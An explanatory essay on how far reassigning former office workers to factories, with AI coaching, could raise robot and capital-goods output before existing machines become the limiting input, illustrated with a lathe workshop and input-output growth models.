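# Moving Workers into Manufacturing: How Far It Could Raise Robot Output Before Machines Run Short

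## Why labour and machines both limit output

Artificial intelligence (AI) may take over most office work some years before robots can do most manual work. Until then, a country would have millions of people who had lost desk jobs, a large demand for robots, and hardly any robots. Those people could work in factories, building robots and the machines that make them. The output they could add depends on how hard existing factories can run, since new ones take time to build.

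Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how AI could speed up physical production, gives reasons to expect AI to automate desk work before physical work. Office tasks happen on computers and leave records that AI systems can learn from, such as documents and meeting notes, while data on physical work is expensive to gather. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but Forethought expects that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. In the meantime, people would do the physical work and AI would direct them.

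Robots' lack of skill could be short-lived. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) That would end the shortage of skill, but robots would still be scarce until more were manufactured. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. With returns that high, Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery, underused factories to raise production, and plausibly more people to take factory jobs while the boom lasts.

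Whether those people would find anything useful to do there depends on the capital stock, which is all the machines, buildings and infrastructure used for production. Capital goods are products used to make other products, such as factory buildings, robots and machine tools (machines that cut or shape metal parts, including parts for other machines). Each year's new capital goods replace what has worn out, and any left over enlarge the stock. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of any other input makes little difference. The short run is the period in which workers can change jobs but the capital stock stays the same. It has no fixed length. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited money, and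 two years or more in most Western countries.

### A workshop with ten lathes

In a made-up example, a workshop makes steel shafts on ten lathes, machine tools that spin a metal bar against a cutting edge. Each shaft takes half an hour to cut, so a lathe that never stopped would make sixteen in an eight-hour shift. With one machinist per lathe, each lathe makes only ten, because it stands idle for three hours while the machinist fetches and loads bars, sharpens tools, measures finished work, sweeps up chips and eats lunch. One of those hours is unavoidable, since nobody can clamp a new bar into a lathe while it is cutting.

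With ten lathes, the first ten workers take one each and add ten shafts apiece. Up to that point labour limits output, and an extra lathe would sit unused. From the eleventh worker on, every lathe is taken, so additional workers can raise output only by reducing the time the lathes stand idle.

| Worker | Job | Shafts added per shift | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | Runs a lathe | 10 each | 100 |
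| 11th | Brings bars, takes away shafts | 9 | 109 |
| 12th | Sharpens and sets out tools | 8 | 117 |
| 13th | Measures finished shafts | 7 | 124 |
| 14th | Clears chips, tops up coolant | 6 | 130 |
| 15th | Covers for machinists on breaks | 4 | 134 |
| 16th | Second carrier | 3 | 137 |
| 17th | Second tool-setter | 2 | 139 |
| 18th | Second relief | 1 | 140 |
| 19th | Waits | 0 | 140 |

Each helper adds less than the one before, because the owner fills the most useful job first and each job filled leaves less idle lathe time to recover. With eighteen people on the shift, the lathes cut for seven hours out of eight. The lathes now limit output, so a nineteenth worker, who could only shape shafts very slowly with a hand file, would add almost nothing. How far people can stand in for machines in real factories is one of the main points in dispute.

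The lathes still stand idle every night and weekend, though, because the shop has so far worked only five of the week's 21 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the owner keeps three shifts a week for maintenance and staffs each of the other 18 with 18 people. At five shifts per person, that takes about 65 workers, and the shop makes 2,520 shafts a week, up from 500 with ten machinists on a single weekday shift. Six and a half times the workforce yields five times the output from the same ten lathes, and a 66th worker would add nothing.

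A single product of three terms describes the whole case:

output = number of machines × staffed hours per machine × output per staffed hour

Weekly output is the number of machines, times the hours each runs per week, times the shafts each makes per hour. At the start, that was 10 × 40 × 1.25 = 500 shafts a week. At the limit, it is 10 × 144 × 1.75 = 2,520. Extra workers can raise all three terms. Assigning more workers to each machine while it runs raised output per hour by a factor of 1.4. Running each machine for more hours raised output by a factor of 3.6, which is most of the gain. Workers could also build more machines, but the number of machines is fixed in the short run.

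The fivefold gain depends heavily on how idle the lathes were to begin with. A shop that already works three shifts on weekdays, with fourteen people on each, makes 1,950 shafts a week, and adding workers until the lathes reach their limit raises its output only 1.3-fold. Automation also reduces the possible gain. A computer-controlled lathe can cut unattended for long stretches, so one machinist can look after several, and there is less idle machine time for extra workers to recover. The example also assumes that every newcomer can do the job properly on the first day, which is optimistic for a tool-setter.

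Unlike the other two ways, building more machines has no inherent limit, but it is slow and competes with other production. An eleventh lathe needs a cast-iron bed, bearings, a motor and a control unit, each made in another workshop with its own machines and limits. It also needs shafts, which leaves fewer for customers until the new lathe is running.

Binder argues that workers are the scarce input in the economy as a whole today. More factories would have no one to staff them, so societies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. A wave of former office workers would ease the shortage by filling empty places on existing shifts, but after that each additional worker would need another machine. Binder adds that the machine tools needed to build more robots are also in short supply.

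### Robots and workers today

Denain and Rivière estimated world robot production in 2025 by type, along with how fast each type had been growing.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
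| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the large numbers at the bottom of the table are mostly irrelevant to factory work, but the arms do matter. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a later and somewhat higher count. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. Most of these robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. Manufacturing employees still outnumber them by about 66 to 1, based on the world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees in the federation's *Press Releases* (2026).

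Humanoids are the type of robot meant to replace human hands in general, and their numbers are rising quickly. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That quarter matched the total for all of 2025, which the firm put at 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. TechNode (2026) gives a separate count of about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and a projection of 60,000 for the full year.

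These figures are imprecise. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported more than 7,000 humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree in the first half of 2026, while TechNode reported about 5,900. For 2025, the research firm Omdia put the world total at just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). These differences probably come partly from how each firm defines a humanoid. The robotics federation counted only full-size machines above 140 centimetres and found about 7,000 sold in 2025, according to the press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). It added that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

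This is still a very small workforce. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If all 60,000 humanoids projected for 2026 worked in factories at that efficiency, they would replace about 30,000 workers on any given shift.

The supply of people is far larger. *Jobs Report* (2026), Money Tracker Daily's summary of the US jobs report for November 2026, put unemployment at 6.9 million, or 4.0% of the labour force, which implies about 166 million people in work. Manufacturing employed between 12 and 13 million of them in the mid-2020s, or roughly one in thirteen. Machinery-making, the branch that builds machine tools, turbines and much other factory equipment, employed a little over one million. If one in a hundred people working outside manufacturing moved into machinery-making, its workforce would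 more than double.

Equipping new workers would be much harder than finding them. Forethought compared the value that US manufacturing added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with the physical capital it used, $5.4 trillion. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) That is more than $400,000 of buildings and machines per worker. Giving five million new workers the same equipment would take over $2 trillion of new capital. This is most of the sector's value added for a year, and a good part of that value added is food, medicine and other things that can't be turned into manufacturing equipment. Capital per worker varies widely, and a chip plant needs far more than a furniture workshop. But the average shows why the first several million new workers would have to share existing machines, on fuller crews and later shifts.

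Geography narrows the options further, because workers in one country cannot easily take factory jobs in another. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, by TechNode's figures, while Omdia found that the American firms Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. The United States would have plenty of workers but almost no humanoid production lines, and would have to start with plants that now make other products.

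### Robot output and the output of all capital goods

People often confuse how far extra workers could raise the output of robots with how far they could raise the output of all capital goods, including robots. The answers can differ by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose one in every hundred shafts from the workshop goes into a robot and the rest go into pumps and tractors. The owner can multiply the supply of robot shafts by a hundred without hiring anyone, by sending every shaft to the robot maker. Total output stays at 500 shafts a week. If the owner then hires enough workers to run the lathes at their limit, total output rises fivefold and the supply of robot shafts reaches 500 times its original level. The extra workers account for only the fivefold increase, so the 500-fold figure greatly overstates their effect.

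Real humanoid production starts from an even smaller share. At Binder's illustrative price of $30,000 each, the 16,000 humanoids of 2025 were worth about $480 million, less than one five-thousandth of the value added by US manufacturing alone. A hundredfold increase would bring them to about $48 billion, still under 2%. Existing suppliers could support much of the early growth. Denain and Rivière identify reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, as the scarcest part. They calculate that current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, some thirty times the 2025 figure, if every suitable reducer went into one. They also estimate that final assembly of ten million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

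Capital goods as a whole start from a large base, and there is much less other production to divert to them. If societies consume four-fifths of what they produce, even turning every restaurant, clothing factory and hospital over to making capital goods could raise capital goods output at most fivefold, and most of those places could not make the switch. Any further increase has to come from working existing machines harder or building new ones. In Binder's model of an economy that automates at full speed, robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and the economy's overall production takes several.

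The slower figure also limits what the robots can do once they exist. A robot on a factory floor does the same job as a worker in the lathe shop, so it needs a machine to tend, a roof and a supply of power. If the ten lathes already have full crews on every shift, adding a sixty-sixth worker, whether robot or person, produces no more shafts.

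## The view that labour can raise output several-fold

Some researchers think human workers could raise physical output perhaps tenfold before robots took over, with AI supplying the skill and planning that most workers lack. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument in June 2023 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Two years later Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the note on industrial growth for Forethought, estimated the size of each part of the gain.

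### Spare hands

Shulman starts with what a human body contributes to production. AI can stand in for the brain, and wheels can do much of what legs do, but hands are harder to replace. Robot hands are expensive, and makers produce them only in small runs, partly because nobody has had software good enough to control them. People have billions of hands and use them for little of the working day. Shulman told Patel that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things or deciding what to change. Shulman put physical hand motion at about 10% of all work.

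If AI did the looking and deciding, people could spend the whole shift moving their hands. Suppose that, of 100 workers, 70 have desk jobs and 30 have manual jobs in which they move their hands a third of the time. Together they supply as much hand motion as ten people who never pause. If all 100 did manual work without pausing, they would supply ten times as much, and most of the increase would come from the former desk workers. Shulman uses roughly this reasoning to conclude that a rich country could expand its supply of hand motion by an order of magnitude. In practice the increase would be smaller, because people need rest from physical work and some must keep doing other jobs, such as running hospitals.

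The 10% is a guess made in conversation. Binder made a more careful count in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* (2026), using O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, to break jobs into tasks. The count covers only the jobs needed by an economy devoted to producing more robots, chips and factories. These jobs are mostly in construction, machinery and other heavy industry. About 33% of their tasks require movement and manual dexterity. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, and 8% involve reading instruments or judging things by eye. A remote worker could do most of the rest, and some of it would no longer be needed.

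By this count, people already in industrial jobs could do about three times as much manual work if AI and sensors took over everything else. A tenfold increase would also require more than three times as many people. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because Binder counts whole tasks, including the looking and thinking involved, while Shulman counts only the motions. If workers move their hands for a third of the time they spend on a manual task, Binder's 33% would be 11% by Shulman's measure.

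Freeing workers' time does not raise output where machines are the bottleneck. In the lathe workshop, a camera could monitor the cut while the machinist loaded another lathe, but only if another lathe were idle.

### AI-directed labour

Most former office workers would not know how to set up a lathe or wire a motor. Shulman proposes that they wear a smartphone on a headset. The AI would see and hear what they were doing and talk them through each movement, coaching them better than any human could. Billions of smartphones already exist, so most of the equipment is in place.

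In AI-directed labour, people do physical work under step-by-step guidance from an AI system. Suppose a former accountant has to replace a worn bearing in a lathe. The AI identifies the model through the camera and tells the accountant which switch to lock off, which bolts to loosen and in what order. If a bolt sticks, it suggests what to try next. When the lathe starts again, it listens for sounds that suggest a fault. The accountant needs steady hands and some patience, but no knowledge of bearings. Shulman did not go into the evidence on skills needed to judge whether novices can work this way.

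Davidson and Hadshar expect this kind of coaching to provide only part of the gain. With cameras and microphones on every worker, an AI could also identify where a whole factory loses time and change the process. On a large project, it could track many people at once and adjust the plan as they worked. Since this needs better software but hardly any new hardware, they expect it to come before factories that run without people. They add that how quickly it happens would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt, and that workers might give up some of their freedom for higher productivity.

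Others hold similar views. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, still lists AI-directed labour as the first of three phases of industrial growth. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the forecaster suggests it as a possible intermediate step, in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled people through construction tasks by phone. Binder gives human workers a narrower role in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. They do the jobs that are hardest to automate, such as plugging in cables when the socket is out of sight, while robots gradually take over the rest.

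Shulman also made an estimate for the whole world, where average income is around $10,000 a year and skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. If AI coaching brought typical workers closer to the rich-country level, their productivity might rise five to ten times. Shulman offered this estimate only "on a naive view if you ignore the delay of capital adjustment". That delay is the time it takes to build tools for the newly productive workers.

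In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that doubling a country's workforce can at least double its output, again once capital has adjusted. His example is Japan, which has few natural resources per person but many people, advanced technology and a great deal of wealth. Like Binder, Shulman thinks that new factories bring limited returns today because there are too few workers to staff them. With ten times as many workers and the same tools, equipment would be scarce instead, and each additional worker would add less. Shulman's numbers describe how much manual work people could supply and what they might produce once they were properly equipped. They don't show how much of the gain would come before the equipment arrived.

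### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar break the gain into three factors and multiply them.

| Source of gain | Increase in physical output | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | Wages of US labourers, and differences in output between workers in the same firm |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× | Differences in productivity between top firms and average ones |
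| More manual workers | about 2× | None; the authors' judgement |
| Together | about 10× | The exact product is 12 |

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar note that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, a twofold range. They also cite two studies of how much output varies between employees of one firm. If output follows a bell-shaped distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average is roughly the best in 740. Such a worker would produce 1.6 times the average according to one study and 1.9 times according to the other. Davidson and Hadshar round up, partly because AI might help people outperform today's best workers.

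The size of this factor should depend on the job. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that, leaving out sales, the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. A worker three standard deviations above the average would then produce about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times the average, respectively. A doubling looks reasonable for skilled trades but too high for simple repetitive jobs, where most newcomers would probably start. A newcomer from an accounts department would also start well below the average machinist's output, so reaching twice that average would take far more than a twofold improvement.

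The factor for better-run organisations is the largest and needs the most care. In the papers that Davidson and Hadshar cite, a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations, a level that about one firm in 44 reaches, because AI could improve planning quickly but would be slower to improve a firm's physical equipment. Their tenfold estimate takes equipment into account only here.

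Differences in equipment could account for a good part of the productivity gap between firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses two measures of how much productivity varies between US plants. One is output per hour worked. The other, total factor productivity, is output per unit of all inputs combined, so having more machines does not in itself raise it. Suppose a second workshop has ten machinists and twenty automatic lathes, and makes 200 shafts a shift where the first makes 100 on its ten lathes. The second workshop makes twice as much per hour worked but the same amount per lathe, so teaching the first owner everything the second one knows would not produce another shaft.

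Output per hour can also mislead because the bureau measures gross output, which includes the value of parts a plant has bought. A plant that assembles purchased gearboxes will show more output per hour than one that cuts its own gears. An entire industry cannot improve by copying the first plant, because some plants must still make the gears.

The worker and firm factors may also overlap. *Opening the Black Box*, which combines US data on plants' occupations and productivity, found a strong positive link between productivity gaps within industries and differences in tasks. If top firms do well partly because they employ better workers, multiplying the worker factor of 2 by the firm factor of 3 counts part of the gain twice. For example, if better workers account for a factor of 1.5 in the threefold gap between firms, management accounts for the remaining factor of 2, and the overall product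 falls from 12 to 8.

Only the last factor, more manual workers, involves moving anyone between jobs. Davidson and Hadshar say that office workers switching to manual labour "could easily be another 2X" but don't elaborate. The number of available people would allow a larger increase, since doubling the manufacturing workforce in the United States would take about one in twelve of the people who now work elsewhere. But reallocation contributes only a factor of 2 to the tenfold estimate. The same method would give a doubling if millions of people changed jobs and AI coaching turned out to be worth little, and a sixfold increase if the coaching worked and nobody moved.

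The range is wide even without these objections. The low ends of Davidson and Hadshar's evidence, 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, give a total of about 5. The high ends, 2 and 3.7, give about 15. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all these numbers.

### The estimate with a fixed number of machines

Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that output is proportional to effective labour, which is the number of workers times what each accomplishes in a well-run firm. Doubling effective labour would then double output, however many machines there are.

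In the lathe workshop, a tenfold gain in labour would raise output only about fivefold, from 500 shafts a week to 2,520, rather than to the 5,000 this view implies. The workshop would have the equivalent of 100 machinists, but about 65 are enough to keep the lathes at their limit, so the other 35 would have nothing to do.

To reach 5,000, the lathes would have to cut each shaft in about 15 minutes instead of 30. AI might save some of that time. Machinists often run a lathe below its best speed for fear of breaking a tool, and an AI that monitors the sound of the cut could estimate that risk more precisely. The owner could also buy bars forged closer to the finished shape, which would leave less metal to remove, but this would shift some of the work to a forging press, which also has limits. Cutting any faster would require stiffer, more powerful lathes, which are new capital.

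Each factor can still get something more out of existing machines.

| Source of gain | How it raises output per machine | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | Faster loading and set-up, fewer rejected parts, quicker repairs | The machine's own cycle sets the pace |
| Better-run organisations | Parts arrive on time, maintenance comes before breakdowns, urgent jobs go to the scarcest machine first | The scarcest machine has no idle time left |
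| More manual workers | Extra shifts, cover for breaks, helpers | Every machine has a full crew on every shift |

Better planning would probably help most, because planners can focus on whichever machine is holding up the rest. Suppose every shaft goes from the lathe to a hardening furnace and then to a grinder, and the furnace is the slowest step. Coaching the lathe operators would only build up a pile of unhardened shafts. A good planner would instead keep the furnace full, perhaps by loading small parts into the gaps between large ones. Total output would rise until the furnace had no spare room.

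Multiplying the gains together, as the estimate does, also overstates their combined effect, because several of them recover the same lost time. In the workshop, a faster machinist, a helper or a better schedule could each recover some of the two hours a shift that a lathe is needlessly idle, but an hour recovered by one can't be recovered again by another. Together they can't exceed the 1.4-fold gain that helpers alone achieved unless they also reduce waste or speed up the cutting itself.

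The proportional rule is nearly true for some work. Binder gives the assembly of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the parts of a car or a robot, as an example of a job that has resisted automation. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but people still route them by hand. A worker needs a board, a few tools and a supply of wire, so twice as many workers could make nearly twice as many harnesses. Much installation and repair work is similar. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, maintenance and repair occupations account for 18% of the manual work. Extra people in these occupations could also keep other workers' machines running for longer. Half of the manual work is in factories, where output depends more on machines, and the remaining 32% is outdoors, where much of the heavy work already depends on excavators and cranes.

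Davidson and Hadshar themselves use a lower figure when they account for machines. In an appendix they ask how quickly factories and equipment could produce more of themselves, and how much AI could shorten that time. Their factors for workers and firms would suggest a sixfold improvement, but they call this aggressive, given how hard it is to build new factories quickly, and use a range of two to four instead. They chose this range by judgement and did not derive it, but it comes closer to answering how much a given stock of machines could produce. In the main text they expect the stage of AI-directed labour to end because "humans can only work so efficiently", though in the workshop a shortage of lathes would end it sooner.

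Shulman describes the same pattern in the history of computing. According to 80,000 Hours, Shulman estimates that each doubling of computation brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, because computation grew faster than the other things needed to make use of it. A sudden increase in workers could run into the same difficulty. Shulman also proposes converting car factories to make robots, which would change what existing machines produce without adding to their number.

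### Workers in poorer countries

The tenfold figure may also be too low, because Davidson and Hadshar mainly measure how much workers differ within one country and one line of work. Shulman's comparison of incomes shows much larger gaps between countries. If AI can supply skill anywhere, a company could hire people where labour is cheap, coach them to the standard of a good American plant and far more than double each worker's output.

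However, part of the gap between countries is a gap in equipment. A worker with a shovel moves less earth than one with an excavator, and advice over a headset will not change that by much. Poor countries have fewer machines per worker, so their labour would reach the machine limit earlier. But their machines may stand idle more often for lack of spare parts, electricity or somebody who can repair them, so AI direction could recover more time per machine there than in a well-run German factory. The wider gap in incomes adds more to what these countries could eventually produce with new equipment than to what they could produce in the first year.

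Even that would depend on institutions. Companies would need permission to open plants, or to direct workers in plants that local firms own, and enough trust in the courts to leave expensive machinery there. They would also need quick customs clearance for parts and a reliable power supply. Shulman expects some governments to make these changes because the rewards would be so large. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he cites Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which attracted investment with favourable rules.

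The country with the best AI would also have to share its coaching systems with other countries. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a nation leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, which would be a strong reason to keep those systems at home or among allies. Bringing foreign workers to the machines would avoid the need to share, but a rich country with millions of its own office workers looking for jobs would have little reason to issue the visas.

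## The view that machines run out first

The tenfold estimate leaves out machines almost entirely. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the machines, buildings and infrastructure of the United States could produce more of themselves if there were always enough labour to run them. At the hours they run today, they could double in a little over a year, provided the economy made almost nothing else. Running the machines for longer hours changes that figure a good deal, but making labour free rather than cheap barely changes it.

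### What each industry makes and uses

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for steel under car-making, for example, gives the dollars of steel in each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

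The latest detailed US table covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 industries from it. Everything an industry makes has to go somewhere, so for each product:

output = supplies used up by industry + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

The steel in a car is a supply that the car industry uses up. A truck bought when an old one is retired is a replacement, and a lathe in a new factory is new capital. Exports would be a fifth term, but Binder treats the country as a closed economy.

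The input-output table covers only the supplies. To work out replacements and new capital, Binder used official statistics on how much capital each industry holds per dollar of yearly output, what that capital consists of and how quickly it wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, while buildings and other structures lose 2–4%. Binder also assigned about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations to the industries that use them, which brought total capital to about $34 trillion.

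The maximum growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the Von Neumann rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. To find it, Binder sets household consumption to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate, *g*:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists every industry's output. Per unit of output, *A* gives the supplies each industry uses up, *D* the capital it must replace each year, and *B* the capital it must have installed. An industry growing at rate *g* must expand its capital at the same rate, so it buys *gB* of new capital per unit of output. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every output above zero, and the *g* for that mix is the maximum growth rate.

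### An economy with two industries

A made-up economy shows how the equation works. It has only machine shops and steel mills, and both use the same kind of machine.

| | Machine shops | Steel mills |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output per machine | 2 machines | 10 tonnes of steel |
| Steel needed per unit of output | 15 tonnes | none |
| Machines that wear out each year | 10% | 10% |

Suppose there are 100 machines, 25 of them in the shops and 75 in the mills. The mills make 750 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 50 machines that the shops make. Ten of the 50 replace machines that have worn out, and the other 40 are additions. Next year there are 140 machines, which the owners divide in the same proportions, and the economy grows by 40% again. No other division would give faster growth, because with more machines in the shops there would be too little steel, and with more in the mills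 some steel would go unused.

This calculation leaves out labour because the example assumes that every machine has the workers it needs. Suppose instead that robots do the work, and each new machine needs a robot that takes a twentieth as much steel and shop time to make as the machine does. The maximum growth rate then falls from 40% to about 38%. Replacing those robots with workers, who take no steel or shop time to make, would only bring the rate back to 40%.

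Running machines for longer would raise the maximum growth rate much more. If every machine ran for 50% more hours, the same 100 machines would make 75 new ones a year instead of 50. Ten machines would still wear out, so the maximum growth rate with free labour would be 65%.

### Results for the US economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the maximum growth rate for four levels of utilisation and three assumptions about the cost of labour. The utilisation levels are based on surveys in which manufacturers report how much their plants could produce.

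| How hard existing plants run | Labour free | Robots and computing at expected cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| At emergency capacity (staffed around the clock, with realistic downtime) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

These annual rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.61 doubles in 1.1 years. At present utilisation, free labour raises the maximum rate from 0.56 to 0.61, a gain of 9%. Going from present utilisation to emergency capacity raises it from 0.56 to 0.79, a gain of about 40%.

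Labour costs matter so little because robots need little capital compared with the equipment they operate. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working almost continuously does the work of about four full-time employees. That is $7,500 per employee replaced, while the $34 trillion of capital in Binder's data comes to roughly $200,000 for each person at work in the United States. Computing adds even less per worker, as Binder estimates that a $425,000 data-centre server, including its share of the building and power supply, could replace about 130 workers. The number of workers is much less certain than the figures for robots, because it depends on researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that spans four orders of magnitude.

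In the table's last column, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, although Binder writes that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Binder says humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is close to ten times the $30,000 in the central case. While robots remain scarce and expensive, free labour could therefore raise the maximum growth rate by much more than 9%. At ten times the expected cost for both robots and computing, it would raise the rate from 0.33 to 0.61.

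Former office workers resemble the free labour in the first column, because nobody has to manufacture them and the economy already feeds and houses them whether or not they work in a factory. They still need training, supervision and transport, so the column somewhat overstates how much they could add to growth. But it is a reasonable upper limit as long as there are enough of them.

Other rich countries have similar rates. Using coarser data on 45 industries, and again treating labour as free, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. The average is 0.54. The United States also has a rate of 0.54 in these data, slightly below its rate in the detailed table.

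Capital needs can matter more than labour costs, even in a small industry such as mining. Companies need more machinery to extract each tonne as they use up the best deposits. If all mines and wells needed twice as much capital, the maximum rate at emergency capacity would fall from 0.79 to about 0.70, mainly because of oil and gas. The entire cost of robots and computing lowers the rate by only 0.06.

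The growth rates also roughly indicate how much more the existing capital could produce. In the two-industry example, running the machines 50% longer raised growth plus wear from 50% to 75%, in exact proportion to output per machine. The same relation holds approximately in the full model. Binder assumes that machines wear out with age, and calculates that if they wore out with use instead, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency capacity and 9 points lower with no downtime. Those differences imply average wear of 7–8% a year. Output per unit of capital would then be about a third higher than now at emergency capacity, and a little over twice as high if plants never stopped.

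A gain of a third is far less than the fivefold gain in the lathe workshop. The workshop's machines started out idle for most of the week, while the US figure is an average over all kinds of capital, much of which already runs day and night. In Binder's data, power stations and other utilities operate 140 hours a week and construction crews only 40. A machine shop on a single shift has much more room to expand than the average suggests, but it would soon need more electricity and steel from plants with less room to expand.

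### The wrong mix of industries

Today's economy could not grow nearly this fast, because it has the wrong mix of industries. Binder compares each industry's current share of output with its share in an economy growing as fast as possible.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4× |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16× |
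| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11× |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6× |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6× |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3× |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres for AI labour | almost none | 0.5% | – |

The first six industries make up about 10% of output now and would need to make up 62%. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because prices would change a great deal. Robots would be a very small part of the total. Most of the rest would be the buildings, machines and metal that robots need to be useful, which human workers need too.

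An economy with a high maximum growth rate can therefore still grow slowly for several years, because that rate applies only when the economy already has the right proportions. In *Growth and Fluctuations*, Jorgenson described steady growth of this kind as an equilibrium "in a highly restricted sense", with one set of proportions and one constant rate. He added that it was not yet clear whether an economy that reached this equilibrium would stay in it.

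This time the two-industry economy has the wrong mix of machines, with only 10 of the 100 in the shops and 90 in the mills. The mills make 900 tonnes of steel a year, but people buy 600 tonnes as cars and cans and intend to keep doing so. The remaining 300 tonnes is enough for 20 new machines, 10 of which replace old ones. The economy grows by 10% in the first year instead of 40%. Its owners can put new machines wherever they help most, and the stock of machines then grows as follows.

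| End of year | Free labour, present hours | Robots needed, present hours | Robots needed, 50% longer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 119 |
| 2 | 124 | 121 | 163 |
| 3 | 144 | 139 | 234 |
| 4 | 171 | 162 | 350 |
| 5 | 209 | 195 | 536 |

With free labour the number of machines doubles late in the fifth year, and with robots it doubles early in the sixth. With robots and longer hours it doubles about halfway through the third year. Growth speeds up in every case because consumption stays the same while the number of machines rises, so a larger share of them can build new machines.

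Longer hours also move the shortage from the mills to the shops. In the first year the mills could supply steel for 50 new machines on top of what people consume, but the ten machines in the shops have time to make only 30, or slightly fewer after making the robots. Extra workers in the mills, however good, would be wasted that year.

### How long the change would take

Binder modelled this change for the real economy, divided into 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new capital. The planner can leave any plant idle but must keep consumption at or above today's level. Foreign trade stays as it is.

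The planner's final goal has little effect on what to build for most of the period. Someone who wants as much electricity as possible in ten years, or as many shoes, should spend most of that time building up machinery, metals and construction, then switch to electricity or shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is faster to take the motorway even if it does not lead straight to the destination.

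Machinery and primary metals double within months because they are so small now that doubling them takes only a modest amount of equipment from other uses. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large industry and each addition needs a great deal of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy, since everything else needs energy.

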